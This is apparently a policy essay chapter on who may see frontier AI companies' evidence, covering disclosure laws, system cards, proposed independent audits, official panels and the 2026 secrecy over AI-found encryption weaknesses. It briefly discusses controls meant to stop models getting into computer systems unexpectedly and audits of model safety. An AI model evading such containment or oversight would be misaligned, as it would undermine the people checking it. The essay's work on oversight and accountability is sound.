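Nobody has yet been harmed by losing control of a superhuman AI, so no user can testify about it, but the public can still say how much risk is acceptable. A panel could decide how much worse a catastrophe would be than a needless pause, which is the ratio used in the inductive-risk formula. Engineers have no special knowledge of that ratio, and the panel can set it without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

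A panel might also change the question. Forecasters in the extinction tournament estimated the chance of futures in which almost nobody survives. Many people might care as much about a future in which everyone survives but no elected government can overrule AI systems, and an extinction estimate would not cover that outcome.

Lay judgment may also improve the forecasts themselves. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting political predictions from experts, and reported in 2005 that specialists did hardly better than experts from other fields. If knowledge of a subject improves predictions so little, forecasters have no good reason to ignore a sceptical outsider. Outsiders are also less likely to share a profession's assumptions, and nurses or accountants may know better than programmers how quickly their workplaces would hand decisions to a machine.

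This argument is good for particular steps in a forecast but weaker for the whole forecast. Tetlock's outsiders were highly educated professionals, and the students he tested did much worse. In Todd's comparison, the general public was also among the groups that most underestimated AI progress. Explaining a forecast to lay people can still expose a bad assumption. Most people would be suspicious of the curve behind *AI 2027* if they heard that it reaches infinity, but the public learned this only because titotal read the code.

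## 2023 to 2026: who may see what AI companies know

Titotal could read the code because the forecasters had published it, but AI companies publish much less. In 1993 Funtowicz and Ravetz called research that its owner can withhold "corporate know-how". They argued that when a dispute over the "right to know" about such research makes a question post-normal, everyone with a stake in the product, the process or its effects is entitled to judge the results.

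Their article does not explain what those people should be allowed to see. A community that sees only a press release can judge the company's reputation but not the evidence.

### Six views of the same model

Access to a frontier AI company's evidence in December 2026 looked roughly like this:

| Group | What it can see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Unreleased models, training records and internal tests, though few see the most sensitive findings | The company |
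| Hired auditors | Whatever the contract allows | The company |
| Government institutes | Some models before release, sometimes with the safeguards off | Mostly the company, by agreement |
| Outside researchers | The public product; a few get more by invitation | The company |
| Journalists | Published documents and leaks | Individual employees |
| The public | The product and the company's reports on it | The company, above a legal minimum |

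The company therefore chooses most of its own reviewers. Even METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative at Anthropic.

The public's main source of information about a new AI model is its system card, a report on the model's tests and known dangers. OpenAI published a 60-page card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and other companies followed. But companies decide what goes into the card and when it appears. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later, when many people were already using the model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gave leading developers an average of 37 out of 100 for openness in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Its questions changed in 2025, which may explain part of the fall.

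### What the law makes companies disclose

California's law on frontier AI has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. New York passed a similar law that gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

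California lets companies remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety from what they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed, justify the removal, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is useful because readers can see where the gaps are. But the state's public-records law does not cover the incident reports, so the public will get only an anonymised yearly summary.

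Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require developers of the most powerful models to provide documents and access to the models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice send the Commission's AI Office a full report on the risks of each of these models. They have to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it would help control the risk.

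Government is the main reader under both systems. This is an improvement because officials can compare reports from different companies. But everyone else has to trust the officials, and sheep farmers in Cumbria learned to be cautious about doing that.

Leaked documents, which Funtowicz and Ravetz counted among their extended facts, are a partial remedy. But leaks depend on employees who may have a lot to lose. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, had refused to sign although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

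California now protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job includes assessing or managing such risks. An engineer on another team who finds the same problem can rely only on general employment law. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protect contractors.

A whistleblower can show that a company hid something. But a leak contains only what one person found alarming and managed to copy, so it is more useful for deciding whether to investigate than for judging how large a risk is.

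### Auditors with a deadline

An auditor can look at the whole file. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent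 committee of its board review compliance by the end of January.

A company could meet the audit deadline by signing a contract on December 31 because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments also don't cover what the auditors may see, who will read their findings, or what happens if the findings are bad.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had set out a much fuller plan in January, in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". This access could cover a model's internal workings, training records and interviews with staff. They want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because a model can do harm inside the company before its release. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds,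 and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more access and covers the company's wider risks, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. Only the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

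Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who had taken different sides on how much evidence AI policy needs, are among the 48 authors, though authorship did not mean endorsing every claim. Several others work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, and would get more work if companies adopted the plan. This interest is a reason to look closely at who pays the auditors, though not to reject the plan.

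In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to the company. Enron collapsed the next year amid an accounting fraud. Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while independent checks found that 59 per cent did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution.

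Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving to or from an AI company, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat results suggest reforming payment first. But an AI model's safety is harder to measure than soot, so the auditors' work would also be harder to check.

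### Seats on the official panels

Several official bodies also judge AI risk, and they choose their members in different ways.

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and leads the writing. More than 30 governments, along with the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, nominate an advisory panel. The writers work mainly from published evidence, including what companies have disclosed, and cannot make companies disclose more.

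The Secretary-General proposed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI from more than 2,600 applicants. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must declare conflicts of interest. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The selection process is careful, but the panel has no power to obtain evidence, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against its appointment.

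The EU's scientific panel can have up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model and ask it to demand documents from the company. Of these bodies, the panel has the clearest legal route to evidence a company would prefer not to share.

The committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act has the opposite problem. Its members usually know how AI products work, but many work for the companies that sell them. Claudia Amodio finds that industry dominates the process. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying, counted 143 members, of whom 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. National standards bodies send the delegates, and the work takes years of meetings. A company that will have to meet the standard can justify the expense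 more easily than a patients' group. Consumer and trade union organisations may attend but not vote.

Collins and Evans would approve of the engineers' experience, but the engineers help write a test their employers must pass, and a product that passes is then legally presumed safe enough to sell. The three scientific bodies select members for expertise and reserve no places for people AI has harmed.

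### Findings too dangerous to publish

The best argument for secrecy is that some true information is dangerous, which philosophers call an information hazard. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of weaknesses they had found in existing encryption. This is a clear case of such a hazard, since replacing encryption takes years. The companies also did not say exactly when they found the weaknesses, and they consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

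This secrecy caused confusion and alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages. On Wednesday 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate acceleration of the move to newer encryption, and eight technology companies supported it. The same day the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Part of the confusion arose because, as *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports, the NSA addressed its call to those responsible for the government's most sensitive networks, but the public read it too. Bitcoin plunged, even security specialists struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and an official assured people that they did not need to hoard food.

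*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) attributes the speculation to the lack of detail. Neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards, or said whether the findings weakened the mathematical assumptions behind them or broke them. The reassurance that there was no immediate threat may well be true, but everyone who vouched for it had a reason to want calm. It would score at most 1 out of 4 for access in the pedigree matrix for AI risk estimates.

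The NSA's history shows why that matters, because outsiders could not tell its honest secrecy from its dishonest secrecy. In the 1970s it helped to shape an encryption standard and would not explain the design, so outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Some twenty years later, one of the designers at IBM confirmed that the standard had protected users against an attack the public had not known about when it was designed. The NSA later promoted a random-number generator that became an official standard in 2006. Outside researchers showed in 2007 that it could contain a back door, and the standards agency withdrew it after leaked documents suggested that it did.

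The government may now extend this arrangement. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the NSA's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that possible rules include security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography.

### Ways to check a secret

One option is to prove a claim without revealing the method, which is what a zero-knowledge proof does. Suppose a woman tells a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He hides them, swaps them or leaves them as they are, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical she could only guess, and the probability of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is

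$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \text{one in a million}.$$

He ends up convinced, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

Google used a proof of this kind in March 2026 to show that a quantum computer could break a common form of encryption with far fewer resources than experts had assumed. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that a team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan found that the proof was flawed and could also be used to "prove" false claims. Google corrected it in April, but its method stayed secret for only a few days. Outsiders could find the flaw because Google had given them something to test. But even a sound proof of this kind can establish only a precise mathematical claim, and "no immediate threat" also depends on what attackers can do.

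Delayed release is simpler. Google's Project Zero normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a fault before it publishes the details. A delay works if people use it to fix the problem and nobody else finds the same thing first. If other researchers have a 5 per cent chance of finding it each month, the probability that it stays secret is $0.95^{12}$, or 54 per cent, for one year and 29 per cent for two. The monthly chance that others will find the encryption weaknesses is unknown, but two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a long delay seems unlikely to keep the findings secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have a date for moving their own systems to newer encryption but have not announced one for publishing the findings.

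Another possibility is to show the finding to a few independent reviewers. CIRG did this kind of work on the lattice results, which several of its members saw two weeks before publication. CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity and work in at least five countries. American security clearances normally require citizenship, so requiring reviewers to have one could exclude some of the best people. CIRG also asks AI companies to disclose which systems they attacked without success and how hard they tried. This request is sensible because a failed attack is some evidence that a system is secure and usually helps attackers much less than a successful one.

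### Aarhus and the right to know

Environmental law has dealt with the conflict between secrecy and the right to know for longer than AI policy has. The Aarhus Convention, which European governments signed in 1998, gives people a right to environmental information held by public authorities. They need not explain why they want it, and the authority must normally reply within a month. Britain's rules under the convention required the University of East Anglia to release its climate station data.

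Authorities can withhold information for reasons such as public security or commercial confidentiality, but they must interpret these exceptions narrowly and weigh them against the public interest. Commercial confidentiality does not cover information on emissions that matters for protecting the environment. In 2019 an EU court used a similar rule to overturn the EU food safety agency's refusal to release unpublished studies of whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer.

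The distinction carries over to AI fairly well. How a company trains a model is like a factory's recipe, and what the model does to people after release is like the factory's emissions. A company could keep its training methods secret and still have to disclose incidents and the rate at which its model gives dangerous advice. By this standard, California is wrong to exempt incident reports from its public-records law, except for reports that would help attackers. The convention also requires authorities to release information that could help people protect themselves from an imminent threat. For encryption, this would mean telling a hospital which systems to replace first, without explaining how to attack them.

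The convention mostly covers records that public authorities already hold, so it would not reach a company's private files unless it were combined with a duty to report. The United States is also not a party to the convention.

### Matching reviewers to access

A workable rule would give reviewers the evidence they need for the questions they are competent to answer, and would not let a company choose its own reviewers. It might look like this:

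| Reviewers | How they qualify | What they see | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | No test | Incident reports, model reports with the gaps marked, audit summaries | What has happened to them, and how bad each kind of mistake would be |
| Researchers and delegates of affected groups | Relevant experience and declared interests; a public body selects them | Detailed incident files and chat records, with names removed | How common a harm is and what causes it |
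| Auditors | Accreditation; assigned by lot and paid from a common fund | Unreleased models, internal tests, staff | Whether the company's claims match its evidence |
| A panel of about five | Nominated by scientific academies in several countries; no ties to the company or agency involved | The dangerous finding itself | Whether public statements about it are accurate, and when to publish it |

Tests of good faith matter most in the second row, since people there handle private data and others will rely on their word. Anyone can still send an objection to the auditors, who would have to answer it in their public summary. For the encryption findings, the panel could have confirmed or corrected the reassurance within days and set a date to reconsider publication. Its members would have staked their reputations on the answer, and they would have had no product or agency to defend.

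The size of the panel is a compromise between secrecy and scrutiny. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the secret in a year, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with five members and 64 per cent with fifty. But five people can share a blind spot, and nobody outside the panel can check their work until the finding is public. Most people with a stake would never see the most alarming evidence and would have to depend on delegates, which is much less participation than Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted.

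The scheme would also be expensive, and the money for the common fund would presumably come from a levy on the companies. Assigning auditors by lot achieves little while only a handful of organisations can do the work. Audits could delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. Most of the scheme needs legislation, because a voluntary accord can't compel a company to accept an auditor it did not choose.

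The most troublesome drawback is that requiring a company to hand over whatever it finds gives it a reason to stop looking. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered the encryption weaknesses because they chose to test their models' ability to break codes before release. Regulators would therefore have to make some tests compulsory and treat an honest report of a dangerous result more leniently than a failure to test.
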